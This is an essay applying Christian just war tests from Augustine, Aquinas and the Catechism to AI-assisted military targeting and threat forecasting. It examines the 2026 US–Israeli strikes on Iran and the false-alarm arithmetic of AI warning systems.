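# The Christian just war tests applied to AI-assisted military decisions

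## The just war tests and the military uses of AI

The just war tradition is Christian thought, from Augustine of Hippo onward, on when a government may fight a war and how its forces may fight it. The *jus ad bellum* tests cover the decision to go to war, and the *jus in bello* tests cover conduct during it. Theologians developed both sets of tests for rulers and soldiers who learned about the enemy from scouts, envoys and their own observation. Armed forces now get part of that knowledge from artificial intelligence (AI) software that identifies vehicles in drone video, proposes people and buildings to attack, estimates how many civilians a strike will kill, or predicts what an adversary will do next. Nearly all the tests depend on facts, so software that supplies those facts affects their results.

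### Augustine's tragic duty and Aquinas's three conditions

Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, never wrote a treatise on war. His views on it come from letters and from passages in longer books. In 418 he wrote *Letter 189* to Boniface, a Roman commander who had asked him for spiritual advice. He assured Boniface that a soldier can please God, citing King David and the centurion whose faith Jesus praised. But he also wrote that peace is the aim and that "war should be waged only as a necessity". He said a soldier must keep his word even to the enemy and owes mercy to the defeated and the captive.

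In *City of God*, Augustine replied to those who said that a wise man will wage just wars by writing that such a man will lament having to wage them. Only the other side's wrongdoing compels him, and that wrongdoing would be a cause for grief even if no war followed. Augustine thought that anyone who considers these evils without pain is worse off still, because "he has lost human feeling". *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), draws on this view and calls war both a result of sin and a tragic remedy for it. Its central case is an attack on innocent people. Love of neighbour normally forbids harming anyone, including the attacker, but here it requires someone to stop him.

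Augustine also wrote that much turns on why men go to war and by whose authority, in a passage that University of Colorado Pressbooks' *St. Augustine of Hippo Just War* reprints. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, made remarks like these into a short list. He did so in his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 40, article 1), in the text that appears online as New Advent's *Question 40. War*. A just war needs three things:

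1. The authority of the sovereign. A private person with a grievance can go to a court, and has no business summoning people to fight. The care of the whole community belongs to its rulers, so its defence does too.
2. A just cause. Those whom the ruler attacks must deserve it "on account of some fault".
3. A right intention. The ruler must aim to advance good or avoid evil. A war with proper authority and a good cause is still wrong if cruelty or the lust for power drives it.

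The article has no separate tests for last resort, chance of success, or proportion between harm and good. Later writers added those.

### The four conditions of the Catechism

The standard modern Catholic version of the just war tests is in paragraph 2309 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's official summary of its teaching. A government may use military force in defence only if it meets four conditions "at one and the same time", so failing any one of them rules the war out.

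The first test is that the damage the aggressor inflicts on the nation or community of nations must be "lasting, grave, and certain". A border scuffle that ends in a day is not lasting, and a trade quarrel is hardly ever grave enough. "Certain" is the hardest requirement for anyone who relies on forecasts, because the wording covers damage that an aggressor inflicts and does not separately mention expected damage. A government that wants to act on a prediction has to argue that the prediction amounts to certainty.

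The second condition is that all other means of ending the damage "must have been shown to be impractical or ineffective". Under this wording, a government need not try a plainly hopeless means, but it must show that the means is hopeless.

Third, there must be serious prospects of success. In the USCCB letter of 1983, the bishops admitted that this test is difficult to apply. They thought it was meant to prevent irrational or futile fighting, and they allowed that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be a proportionate act of witness. So a small country facing a large invader does not automatically fail the test.

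The fourth condition is that the use of arms must not produce evils and disorders graver than the evil it is meant to remove. The Catechism adds that the power of modern means of destruction weighs very heavily in judging this condition.

Paragraph 2309 ends by assigning the evaluation of all four conditions to "the prudential judgment of those who have responsibility for the common good". This gives officeholders the decision but does not guarantee that they will decide correctly. Under paragraph 2313, blind obedience does not excuse anyone who carries out a criminal order, and the American bishops wrote in 1983 that just war teaching, properly understood, makes room for conscientious dissent.

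This list differs from Aquinas's on just cause. For Aquinas, a just cause is a fault on the part of those attacked, and he quotes a definition of just war as one that avenges wrongs. The modern Catholic texts no longer accept punishment as a reason to fight. The US bishops wrote in 1983 that if wars of retribution were ever justifiable, the risks of modern war mean they no longer are. InfoVaticana's *Bishops of the United States recall the doctrine of the just war* (2026) reported that in April 2026 James Massa, the chairman of the bishops' doctrine committee, restated the narrower rule that a nation may take up arms only in legitimate defence and as a last resort.

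### The full list, and two words with two meanings each

A longer checklist appears in USCCB's *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (1993). For the decision to go to war it has seven tests:

- Just cause: force may answer only a grave public evil, such as aggression or a massive assault on a whole population's basic rights.
- Comparative justice: both sides may have real grievances, but one must have suffered significantly more injustice than the other.
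- Legitimate authority: only a properly constituted public authority may wage war.
- Right intention: the government fights for the just cause and for nothing else.
- Probability of success: the cause must not be futile.
- Proportionality: the good that the war can achieve must outweigh the destruction it will bring.
- Last resort: the government must have seriously tried the peaceful alternatives and run out of them.

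Three tests apply to conduct within the war. The first, which most writers call discrimination, forbids any direct attack on civilians. The second, proportionality, forbids force that causes disproportionate harm to civilian life and property. The third is right intention, which still applies during the war and rules out acts of vengeance.

Necessity can be confusing because it means something different in each group. Before a war it means last resort: no peaceful means would work. Within a war it means that no less harmful means would achieve the legitimate aim. The bishops put this second sense under proportionality, where they ask for no more force than is militarily necessary. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who had been his department's chief responsible AI ethics officer, separates necessity from proportionality, with good reason. In a 2024 talk to a conference on Christianity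 and national security, he described a commander with two ways of killing the same very important target. The first will kill one civilian and the second will kill two. Both are proportionate, since the good outweighs the harm either way. The commander has a reason to choose the first only if a separate rule requires him to cause the least harm possible.

Proportionality also applies both before and during a war. Before a war it is a judgement about the war as a whole, and the 1983 letter includes the effects on other countries and on the international community. Governments have to keep making that judgement as the fighting goes on. The American bishops eventually concluded that the Vietnam War had done so much damage to the adversary and to American society that continuing it was unjustifiable. Within a war, proportionality also means weighing the military advantage of each attack against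 all the harms one can reasonably expect. The bishops asked commanders to think especially of the poor and helpless, who usually have the most to lose.

A war worth fighting can include a raid that did more harm than good. Raids that each look proportionate can also ruin a country when taken together, and an officer who sees one strike at a time is badly placed to notice.

### Double effect in a bombing raid

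Christians usually appeal to the doctrine of double effect to explain how an army can fight near a city if civilians may never be the object of attack. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Aquinas with introducing it. The source is the *Summa*'s article on self-defence (II-II, question 64, article 7), available online as CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, only one of which need be intended. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, not to kill the attacker.

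Suppose an air force wants to destroy a munitions factory next to a block of flats, and expects the raid to kill ten people in the flats. Under the doctrine, the commander considers four questions.

1. Is the act good, or at least permissible, in itself? Destroying an enemy arms factory in a just war is.
2. What does he intend? He wants the factory out of use. If the flats turned out to be empty he would be relieved, and he would bomb the factory anyway.
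3. Do the deaths help him to reach his aim? They do not. The raid works just as well if everyone in the flats survives.
4. Is the harm proportionate? Ten deaths might be tolerable if the factory supplies most of the enemy's shells, and would not be if it makes belt buckles.

Suppose a second commander bombs the flats so that the workers, having lost their families, stop coming to the factory. The same ten people die and production stops, as in the first case. But this commander uses their deaths to stop production, and no military gain can make that lawful.

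Aquinas's text gives this reasoning less support than people often assume. He discusses a private man fighting an attacker. He says that soldiers, who act with public authority, may intend to kill the enemy, and he says nothing in the article about bystanders. His remark about proportion concerns a man who "uses more than necessary violence", which is closer to Chapa's rule of least harm than to a weighing of deaths against gains. Weiss (2017) goes further and argues that Aquinas holds it unlawful to cause innocent deaths that one foresees or could foresee, even if one does not intend them. On that reading, the first commander also does wrong. Most of the later tradition has allowed the raid but has never set a limit on how many deaths are acceptable. The American bishops raised that question in 1983 and left it open.

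### Prudence, moral certainty and culpable ignorance

Applying these tests takes prudence, Aquinas's name for the virtue of judging rightly what to do in a particular case. In a 1993 statement, the USCCB warned against treating the tradition as "a set of mechanical criteria that automatically yields a simple answer", and accepted that people of good will may reach different conclusions. The bishops added that any application of the tests depends on accurate information, which is hard to get under political pressure. This point bears directly on software.

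Moral theologians use the term moral certainty for confidence that falls short of proof but leaves no reasonable doubt about acting. This is the most natural way to read "certain" in the Catechism, since nobody has mathematical proof of an enemy's plans. It does not correspond to any fixed percentage. A program may give a 95 per cent probability that a man is a fighter, but the officer still has to ask what accounts for the other five per cent and whether another hour of watching would settle it. If he could remove the doubt by waiting and chooses not to, he acts against a reasonable doubt. The number of judgements also matters, because 95 per cent accuracy over a thousand of them means fifty mistakes.

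When someone acts on a false belief, the tradition asks whether he could and should have known better. If so, his ignorance is culpable and does not excuse him. Aquinas comes close to this when he discusses killing by chance, in the article after the one on self-defence. He holds that a man doing something lawful is not guilty of a resulting death if he takes due care, but that without due care he "does not escape being guilty of murder". Aquinas's example is Lamech, a figure in Genesis who in Jewish tradition shot a man he mistook for a wild beast. Lamech did not want to kill anybody, but he was guilty because he had not looked carefully enough.

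The judge in book XIX of Augustine's *City of God* illustrates the opposite case, ignorance that nobody can help. He cannot see into people's minds, so he has witnesses and suspects tortured to find out the truth, and sometimes condemns the innocent as a result. Augustine acquitted him of malice because his ignorance and his office compel him, but thought a pious judge would beg God for release from such necessities. Few Christians today would accept that the judge had to torture anyone, and this weakens his excuse a good deal, since some of his ignorance came from the method his own court had chosen. A modern headquarters can put itself in the same position by adopting a system that produces targets faster than its officers can check them.

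### Who shares the tradition, and who rejects it

The documents so far have been mostly Catholic, but Protestants share the same body of thought. Martin Luther asked in 1526 whether soldiers, too, can be saved, and answered that they can. Lutherans also still go back to Augustine, the source they share with Catholics. Duling (2016), in *Saint Augustine and the Doctrine of the Just War*, told a gathering of fellow Lutherans in Iowa that anyone who considers the theory has to know Augustine. The Anglican Oliver O'Donovan has described just war as an extension of the judgement that governments exercise in their courts. Nigel Biggar, also an Anglican, has defended the older idea that a just war punishes wrongdoing, which the Catholic bishops gave up.

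The American Methodist Paul Ramsey did more than anyone to revive just war thinking among Protestants in the twentieth century. He held that Christians who fight are not making an exception to the commandment against murder. Christianity Today quotes him as calling their participation "an expression of the Christian understanding of moral and political responsibility". The American Catholic bishops instead begin with a strong presumption against force and then ask what could override it. Political Theology Network's *The Challenge of Peace and the Presumption Against War* recounts that the ethicist James Childress had argued similarly. He presupposed a duty to do no harm and derived the just war tests from the need to justify overriding it.

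This disagreement affects how a leader treats doubtful evidence. If there is a presumption against force, an uncertain report of a threat is a reason to hold back. If defending the innocent is a duty of love, failing to act on a true warning is also a serious wrong, so a leader has to fear that error as well as acting on a false one. The two positions differ less in practice than in theory, because the bishops also say that governments must defend their people against unjust armed attack.

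Christian pacifists reject the just war tests altogether, and the earliest evidence supports them. The 1983 letter quotes Justin, who wrote in the second century that Christians had turned their swords into ploughshares, and Cyprian, who wrote in the third that the innocent may not kill even an aggressor. Quakers, Brethren and Mennonites still hold this view as churches, while Catholics may hold it as individuals. Under paragraph 2306 of the Catechism, those who renounce violence bear legitimate witness, provided they do not harm the rights of others. Some Catholics want the Church to do more than permit pacifism. Pax Christi (2025), a Catholic peace movement, argues that the idea of a just war encourages arms industries, arms races and the training of people to kill. It also argues that technology, including drones and robotics, makes it easier to drift into war. Pope Leo XIV called just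 war theory "outdated" in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* but kept the right to self-defence, as National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just* reported.

### What AI does in a military staff, and which test it touches

The term "military AI" covers two kinds of system. AI decision support is software that sorts data, proposes targets or forecasts outcomes for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on whether a human or the system makes the final decision, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A program that marks a building on a map and waits for an officer to decide is decision support, while a drone that finds and hits a truck on its own after someone launches it is an autonomous weapon.

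Chapa's talk was about autonomous weapons, and he thought that whether they can meet the just war tests depends on where they are used. In air combat, sensors have identified enemy planes beyond visual range for decades, so discrimination is feasible, and civilians are seldom close enough to be hit. At sea, a machine can tell an aircraft carrier from a cruise ship, but discrimination is much harder if the enemy uses fishing boats for military purposes, and Chapa would leave that problem to people. On land, there are far more objects in view, and a tank in a schoolyard raises a question of proportionality that a tank in an empty desert does not. He concluded that armed forces should start where the tests are easiest to meet. This is sensible, but the talk was short and impromptu, and he argued from plausibility without performance data. His argument is also least reassuring about fighting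 in cities, where most of the civilians are.

Chapa also made a point about necessity that applies to both kinds of system. Officials justify buying them by saying the United States needs them to deter China. That justification does not hold in a small conflict in Africa or the Middle East, but in Chapa's view only self-discipline stops a commander from using them there.

Jeffrey Bishop, a physician and professor of philosophy and theology, is more hostile. He told Camosy, in *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*, that defenders of autonomous weapons make a reasoned case: more precise attacks, fewer civilian deaths, less risk to one's own soldiers, and perhaps no repetition of the My Lai massacre. But he objects that a good officer on the spot can, out of mercy, find a way to avoid killing even enemy combatants, and he doubts that a statistical model will ever search for one. He and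 Chapa are partly addressing different questions, since Chapa asks whether a machine can satisfy the rules and Jeffrey Bishop asks whether a just soldier does more than that.

Decision support keeps a person in charge, but how far this avoids the difficulty depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds is formally the judge but exercises very little judgment. Augustine's worry about losing human feeling also arises. When an audience member asked Chapa whether killing at such a remove would make people apathetic, he replied that critics had predicted the same of drone crews, but later studies found that their risk of post-traumatic stress matched that of crews in ordinary aircraft. Chapa thought that nobody yet knows the effect of AI, which moves a person further back in the chain of causes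 rather than physically further away.

Staffs use decision support in four main ways, and each one touches different tests.

The first use is sorting data. Software goes through video, satellite images and intercepted messages and labels what it finds. The US military's Maven system is the best-known example. The relevant test is discrimination, which rests on the duty of due care. A wrong or outdated label can pass through every later step, and people further along may assume a colleague has confirmed it.

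Some programs go a step further and propose targets. They compare people or buildings with known military targets and list likely matches. This again concerns discrimination. If the program wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter and an officer orders the strike, the officer means to kill that person. The death is therefore not a side effect, and double effect does not excuse him, however important the supposed target was. Only ignorance can excuse him, and only if he took due care, so his case is like Lamech's, not that of the commander who bombed the factory.

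The third use is estimating civilian harm. A program can combine the power of a bomb, the construction of a building and the likely number of people inside to calculate an expected number of deaths. This bears on proportionality in attack, but somebody still has to judge what the target is worth, and the tradition has no table of acceptable numbers. The case for such tools is stronger under necessity, because they can compare a heavy bomb with a light one, or a strike at noon with one at midnight, and find the option that harms the fewest people. If such a tool proves reliable, a commander who has it and ignores it may be failing in due care. But the estimate does harm if he treats it as the number of deaths he is permitted to cause.

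The fourth use, forecasting threats, affects the decision to go to war. Analysts may ask a model how likely an adversary is to attack, whether a sensor reading shows a real missile, or how the other side will respond to a strike. The answers bear on four tests: whether the damage is certain enough to be a just cause, whether peaceful means have run out, whether the war can succeed, and whether it would do more harm than good. An error in a forecast is harder to discover than a mistaken target, because a government that strikes first to prevent an attack may never learn whether the attack was coming.

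Forecasts also raise the question of legitimate authority. The Catechism gives the judgement of whether a war is just to those responsible for the common good. A model holds no office and cannot be held responsible for a war. A leader may take advice from it, as leaders have always done from generals and spies, but he can ask a general for reasons and dismiss him if they are bad. If he goes to war on a forecast that neither he nor his staff can explain, he still has the authority that Aquinas required but has not made the judgement that the Catechism assigns to him.

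## The decision to attack Iran in February 2026: just cause and predicted threats

Early on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Within two weeks an American cardinal had called the war morally illegitimate, and in April the US vice president cited the just war tradition against the pope. The hardest question in their dispute is whether a government may attack to prevent something its enemy has not yet done. If it may never do so, a forecast of a threat cannot justify war, whether the forecast comes from an analyst or from AI software.

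### The stated cause

President Donald Trump announced the war in an eight-minute video, whose text Fortune (2026) published. He said the aim was to defend Americans "by eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime". He claimed that Iran was still developing its nuclear programme and planned to build missiles that could reach the United States. According to the Center for Israel Education (2026), he also pointed to nearly half a century of hostile conduct by Iran's government and blamed its negotiators for the failure of diplomacy. He did not name regime change as an American goal, but he urged Iranians to rise up and change their government.

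Israel attacked at the same time in its own operation, Roaring Lion. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the purpose was to roll back a threat to Israel's survival. The United States joined that campaign and struck Iran's main nuclear sites.

Trump's speech contains two arguments for just cause. The first is based on wrongs that Iran has already done, and it resembles Aquinas's requirement that those attacked be at fault. The second is based on predictions of harm that Iran may do. The word "imminent" fits this second argument badly, because a missile that a country only plans to develop is years from being used.

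The timing of the strikes raises the question of whether war was a last resort. Catholic World Report's *Several cardinals show grave concern about Iran war* (2026) describes American talks with Iran over uranium enrichment as "inconclusive" when the strikes began. Inconclusive talks have not yet failed, so they do not by themselves meet the Catechism's condition of last resort. A defender of the war could answer that Iran was using the talks to gain time. In that case, last resort also depends on a forecast of how soon Iran could have built a weapon and whether it would have done so.

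### The judgements of McElroy, Broglio and Leo

In March, Cardinal Robert McElroy, the archbishop of Washington, listed six just war conditions in Catholic Standard's *In interview, Cardinal McElroy says U.S. entry into war with Iran* and said a government must clearly meet all of them at once. In his view, the United States failed at least three.

McElroy began with just cause, saying that the United States was not responding to an "existing or imminent and objectively verifiable attack by Iran". Under that standard, a president's sincere certainty is not enough, because other people must also be able to check the evidence. McElroy added that Pope Benedict XVI had categorically rejected preventive war, and that accepting it would jeopardize all limits on the causes of war. Benedict made his best-known remark on the subject in 2002, when he was still Cardinal Ratzinger and the United States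 was preparing to invade Iraq. He said that the concept of preventive war does not appear in the Catechism. That is weaker than a ban, but the Catechism's wording about damage that an aggressor inflicts supports McElroy's conclusion.

The war failed the test of right intention because its aims were unclear. McElroy counted several goals in the first days alone, including destroying Iran's weapons, overthrowing its government, founding a democracy and obtaining unconditional surrender. Confused public statements may not prove confused or wicked aims, but they make the next test harder to apply, since nobody can weigh the harm of a war against an intended good that keeps changing.

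That test was proportionality. McElroy thought it "far from clear" that the benefits would outweigh the harm, and mentioned a possible civil war in Lebanon, the strain on the world's oil supply, the disintegration of Iran and immense casualties. His reasoning puts the burden of proof on the government, because a war fails the test if the balance is unclear. This reflects the presumption against force, but a follower of Ramsey might ask him to give the same weight to the uncertain harm of leaving Iran alone.

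McElroy gave no verdict on the other three conditions: legitimate authority, last resort and a reasonable hope of success. Authority was open to question. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that critical lawmakers had spent days asking why Trump had not explained the need for war to Congress or the public. McElroy reached his verdict even though he said that people rightly saw Iran's government as brutal, a source of terrorism and one that should be replaced.

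The Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, reached the same conclusion later in March. Adibuah (2026), in *Vatican secretary of state says war on Iran is not just*, quotes him as saying the war "does not seem to meet the conditions".

Archbishop Timothy Broglio, who leads the Catholic archdiocese for the US armed forces, was more hesitant. CBS News' *Military archbishop says "it's hard" to see Iran war* reported that, in an interview for Easter Sunday, he accepted that Iran's nuclear work was a threat but said that the war was "compensating for a threat before the threat is actually realized". For that reason, he thought that just war theory did not justify the war, according to Mediaite's *Military Archbishop Condemns Iran War in Easter Sunday Interview*. He also allowed that the administration might have information that left it no other choice, and said that he could not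 judge this. Secret evidence would answer his objection if it showed that Iran was about to attack, but not if it showed only that its nuclear programme was further along.

On a flight to Madrid on 6 June, Pope Leo XIV told journalists who asked about Iran, "There is no just war there" (Giangrave, *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'*, 2026). He did not go through the criteria, and he thought the theory itself was out of date, saying in the same conversation that it comes from centuries when people could not imagine today's weapons.

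### The case for the war

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, invoked just war theory in April when he replied to Pope Leo's statement that God is never on the side of those who once wielded the sword and now launch bombs. Vance cited a tradition of more than a thousand years and told the pope to be careful when he talks about theology. He also asked whether God had been on the side of the Americans who liberated France from the Nazis, according to Mail.ru's *Ватикан обвинил ЕС в двойных стандартах к мировым конфликтам*. The next morning, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House and a Southern Baptist, called just war doctrine "very well settled", according to Letters from Leo (2026), a newsletter hostile to the administration.

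The moral theologian Tobias Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, complains that both men mentioned the theory without attending to its principles. The French example supports his complaint. Germany had invaded France in 1940 and still occupied it four years later, so the liberators were not acting on a predicted threat. The example is a good reply to a pacifist because it shows that some wars are just, but neither McElroy nor Broglio had denied that such a war can be just.

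Vance later told NBC News that new technologies of warfare mean "you have to update just war doctrine". This argument is more interesting, because a government that had to wait for the launch of a nuclear missile could lose a city. George W. Bush's administration made a similar argument in 2002, when it proposed adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who could strike without visible preparation.

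The tradition also offers a defence that does not depend on a predicted threat. On this view, attacks by militias that Iran armed and the bombing of June 2025 meant that the United States and Israel were already at war with Iran. The February campaign was then part of an existing war, and destroying missile factories is a reasonable aim within a war even if it could not justify starting one. The argument fits the older idea of just cause, which counts past wrongs, better than it fits the Catechism. It holds only if hostilities were continuing in February 2026, when the two sides were negotiating. The same reasoning would also have allowed Iran to attack American bases in January, since American aircraft had bombed its territory seven months before.

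### Pre-emptive and preventive war

A pre-emptive war responds to an attack that is under way or about to begin. For example, the enemy has fuelled its bombers and given the order to attack, and the defender strikes before the bombers take off. A preventive war responds to a forecast of an attack. The enemy is building up its strength or seems hostile, and the defender strikes now because it expects that fighting later would be worse.

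Lawyers often take their standard for pre-emption from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that the British had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most just war writers accept a similar standard. If a man is aiming a gun at someone, he has already begun to do wrong, and his victim may act before he fires. But it would be wrong to attack a man because he may buy a gun next year, since he has done nothing yet and can change his mind.

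The serious argument for prevention is that the chance to act may pass before the threat becomes imminent. Once a hostile state has nuclear weapons, attacking it may be too dangerous, so a government that waits for certainty may no longer be able to defend itself. But its enemy can reason the same way. By late February the United States had assembled its largest force in the Middle East in years, and an attack was widely expected. An Iranian general could have argued that his own chance to act was passing, and he would have had better evidence of a coming attack than Trump described in his video. Parolin was warning about this sort of reasoning when he said that the American rationale for striking first risked setting "the whole world … ablaze", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

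In June Leo gathered the world's cardinals in Rome and put just war on their agenda. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), head of the Vatican's doctrine office, told them in *The Culture of Power (On the Theory of Just War)* that governments were using Catholic teaching to justify "the most unjust wars". The English text of his address says "preemptive wars", while Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars* has "preventive", which matches his description. He said such wars rest on possible but unproven preparations for an attack and on "mere assumptions about what another country might do". He read the Catechism's first two conditions as requiring strict and proven necessity, and he wanted the Church to define legitimate self-defence more narrowly.

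Fernández named Gaza, Lebanon and Ukraine as examples, but not the Iran war. Gaza is an odd choice, because Israel's campaign there followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the main moral questions about it concern proportionality and discrimination. His phrase "mere assumptions" also does not cover the difficult case of a forecast from a carefully tested system, which is more than an assumption but less than proof. If necessity must be "proven", as he said, such a forecast is not enough, but he did not explain what would count as proof.

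He also described proportionality as a relation between the attack suffered and the defensive response, including its effects. A Catholic blog, The Underground Thomist, objected to this usage at the cardinals' meeting. It argued that proportionality compares the harm a war will do with the good it will achieve, including the future harm it prevents, not with the damage from the enemy's latest raid. The blog had Gaza in mind and is right about the traditional meaning. But its reading gives forecasts more weight. If a government may count the harm it prevents, a predicted nuclear attack will outweigh almost any number of deaths from bombing, even when the prediction is weak. The separate test of just cause prevents a weak prediction from justifying war, however favourable the calculation of harm.

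In *From aggression to response to aggression*, Kurian (2026) interviewed a canon lawyer who saw no need to question the theory itself. He thought people had moved from a theory that justified responses to aggression to one that justifies aggression. USCCB's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* (2026) reported that McElroy was harsher by then, saying the theory had become "a very elastic set of criteria" that governments can easily manipulate. Leo closed the consistory by asking for further theological work on self-defence, so the Catechism's text stands for now.

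### How sure must a ruler be?

Two Spanish theologians discussed this question at length. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican, gave his lecture *On the Law of War* at Salamanca in 1539. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit, wrote a disputation on war that appeared in 1621, after his death.

Vitoria held that the only just cause for starting a war is a wrong received, so a forecast of a wrong is not enough. He also rejected the argument that soldiers may kill an enemy's children because they would grow up to fight, answering that it is intolerable to kill anyone for a future sin. He was writing about individuals in a captured city, but conscripts who die in a preventive war are in a similar position, since they die for something their government has not done.

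Vitoria then argued that a ruler's sincere belief in his cause is not enough to make a war just, because the ruler may have been careless, and because if it were enough, most wars would be just on both sides. The ruler must examine the case with great care and listen to those who oppose the war. He should also consult wise and upright people who speak freely and without anger or greed. Vitoria did not want war to rest on the judgement of the king alone, or even of the king and a few advisers. He thought councillors who could prevent an unjust war but fail to examine its causes share the blame for it.

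Ordinary subjects have a lighter duty. They may trust their superiors unless the signs of injustice are so plain that ignorance is no excuse, but a soldier convinced that a war is unjust must not fight in it. Broglio's remark that officials may know more than he does is consistent with this trust in superiors. The soldier's duty to refuse conflicts with American military practice because, as Broglio pointed out, a service member can object only to war in general, not to a particular war.

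When the arguments on both sides leave a real doubt, Vitoria favours whoever is in peaceful possession. A king who thinks he may have a claim to a neighbour's province cannot seize it while the doubt lasts. Applied to a forecast of a threat, the rule suggests that a state should not break the peace while the forecast remains in real doubt.

Suárez was more permissive. He too required a diligent inquiry, but he compared the ruler to a judge and allowed him to act if his own claim proved more probable. If the claims were equally probable, the party in possession kept the territory, and if neither possessed it, they should divide it or settle the matter in some other peaceful way. The probability he discusses is that of a legal claim, such as the ownership of a province, so his rule does not allow an attack whenever the probability of a threat passes 50 per cent. He also requires a grave wrong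 that the ruler cannot put right by any other means, and he sets no probability at which a future attack becomes a just cause.

The American decision looks weak by these standards, though part of the evidence is missing. Trump may have heard objections in private despite his silence towards Congress. But Vitoria wanted the opponents of a war to be heard before it began, and critics in Congress did not yet have the government's reasons to respond to.

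### What an AI forecast could add

None of these sources shows that an AI forecast influenced the decision to attack Iran, though one may have existed, since governments rarely publish the intelligence behind a war. On the public evidence, the case helps examine how certain a threat must be to justify an attack, but not how well AI software predicts threats. The strike on the Minab school raises a separate question about AI's part in choosing targets once the war had begun.

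A future government could still rely on such a system to detect preparations for an attack or to predict one. Software can search satellite images and intercepted messages for signs that crews are fuelling missiles or that hospitals near a border are stocking blood. Detecting these signs could help a ruler recognise a real case for pre-emption. Predicting whether a hostile leader will decide to attack next year is much harder, because he may not have decided yet. Leo's encyclical touches on the danger of relying on such predictions in its phrase about defence turning into threat prediction.

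Even a system that sounds accurate can mislead. Suppose that attacks occur in 1 per cent of crises, and that a system catches 90 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other crises. Take 10,000 crises:

- An attack comes in 100 of them. The system raises the alarm in 90 and misses 10.
- No attack comes in the other 9,900. The system raises the alarm anyway in 495.

The system has raised 585 alarms, and 90 of them, about 15 per cent, were right. This surprises many people, who assume that if a system catches 90 per cent of attacks, an alarm is 90 per cent certain. Attacks are so rare that false alarms for 5 per cent of the countries not planning one outnumber correct alarms for 90 per cent of those that are. A government that went to war at every alarm would fight 90 wars against countries that were going to attack and 495 against countries that were not.

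An alarm of this quality falls far short of moral certainty, and it fails even the loose standard of "more probable", borrowed from Suárez. For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong, the designers would have to keep false alarms below about 0.9 per cent of the quiet crises. For 95 per cent of alarms to be right, they would have to keep false alarms below one in 2,000 quiet crises. No government has records of enough comparable crises to check such a figure.

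The answer changes if other evidence already points to an attack. Suppose an enemy is massing troops and analysts put the risk at 20 per cent before they consult the system. The same alarm raises it to about 82 per cent. But that figure holds only if the system draws on evidence the analysts have not already used. If it has analysed the same photographs, the staff are counting the same evidence twice.

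Defenders of these systems can rightly reply that human intelligence has the same weakness. The calculation is identical for a spy who catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the other cases. In 2003 the United States and Britain relied on human analysts when they invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Software may have an advantage, because its makers can test it on past crises and publish its errors, while few ministers know how often their intelligence chiefs have been wrong.

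The reply shows that a ruler should doubt both analysts and software. Vitoria's rule of consultation requires a minister to question advice, which is easier to do with an analyst than with a program. Software can also reassess a crisis far more often. If it did so every day for a month, with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 79 per cent of quiet crises.

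A better argument for such systems is that warning protects the innocent. A 15 per cent risk of attack is fifteen times the usual risk in this example, and a government that ignored it would be failing in its duty to its own people. But before it bombs anyone, it can put air defences on alert, move families away from likely targets, check the evidence by other means, telephone the other government and ask a third country to mediate. These measures require far less certainty than a war does, because a mistake does far less harm. An adversary may take an alert for preparation to attack, so the government should explain to the other side what it is doing and why.

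## Proposals to use AI in advising governments on going to war

A warning system assesses only whether an attack is coming. Some researchers expect governments to also ask AI whether force is the last resort, whether it will succeed, and whether it will do more good than harm. These tests seem to suit software because all three depend on predictions. A leader has to compare the probable results of fighting with those of not fighting.

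### From prediction to recommendation

*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, by the international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), described how governments might use AI when deciding whether to go to war. Deeks wrote on Lawfare that the three believed their project was the first to consider the question. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have since edited two collections of articles on it. The collections are part of a research project that ran from 2022 to 2025 and also produced a policy report, the Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025).

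Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to enter these decisions in two forms. One is automated self-defence, in which a program answers an attack without waiting for a person. This is most likely with cyber attacks, which happen too fast for people to respond. Deeks and colleagues warn that two such programs could put their countries into an armed conflict before either government knew. A hostile state could also route an attack through a third country's computers so that the victim's program hits the wrong enemy. Deeks and colleagues recommend that an automatic response do only what is needed to stop the attack until a person can review it. This limit also supports the test of legitimate authority, because it leaves the decision to go to war with the officials who have the authority to make it.

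The other form is decision support, which *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) divides into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems. In a border crisis, a descriptive system shows where the enemy's tanks are, a predictive one estimates a 70 per cent chance that they will cross, and a prescriptive one recommends bombing the bridges. The prescriptive system comes closest to doing the leader's job, because software can rank options only after somebody has decided which results are good and how much each matters.

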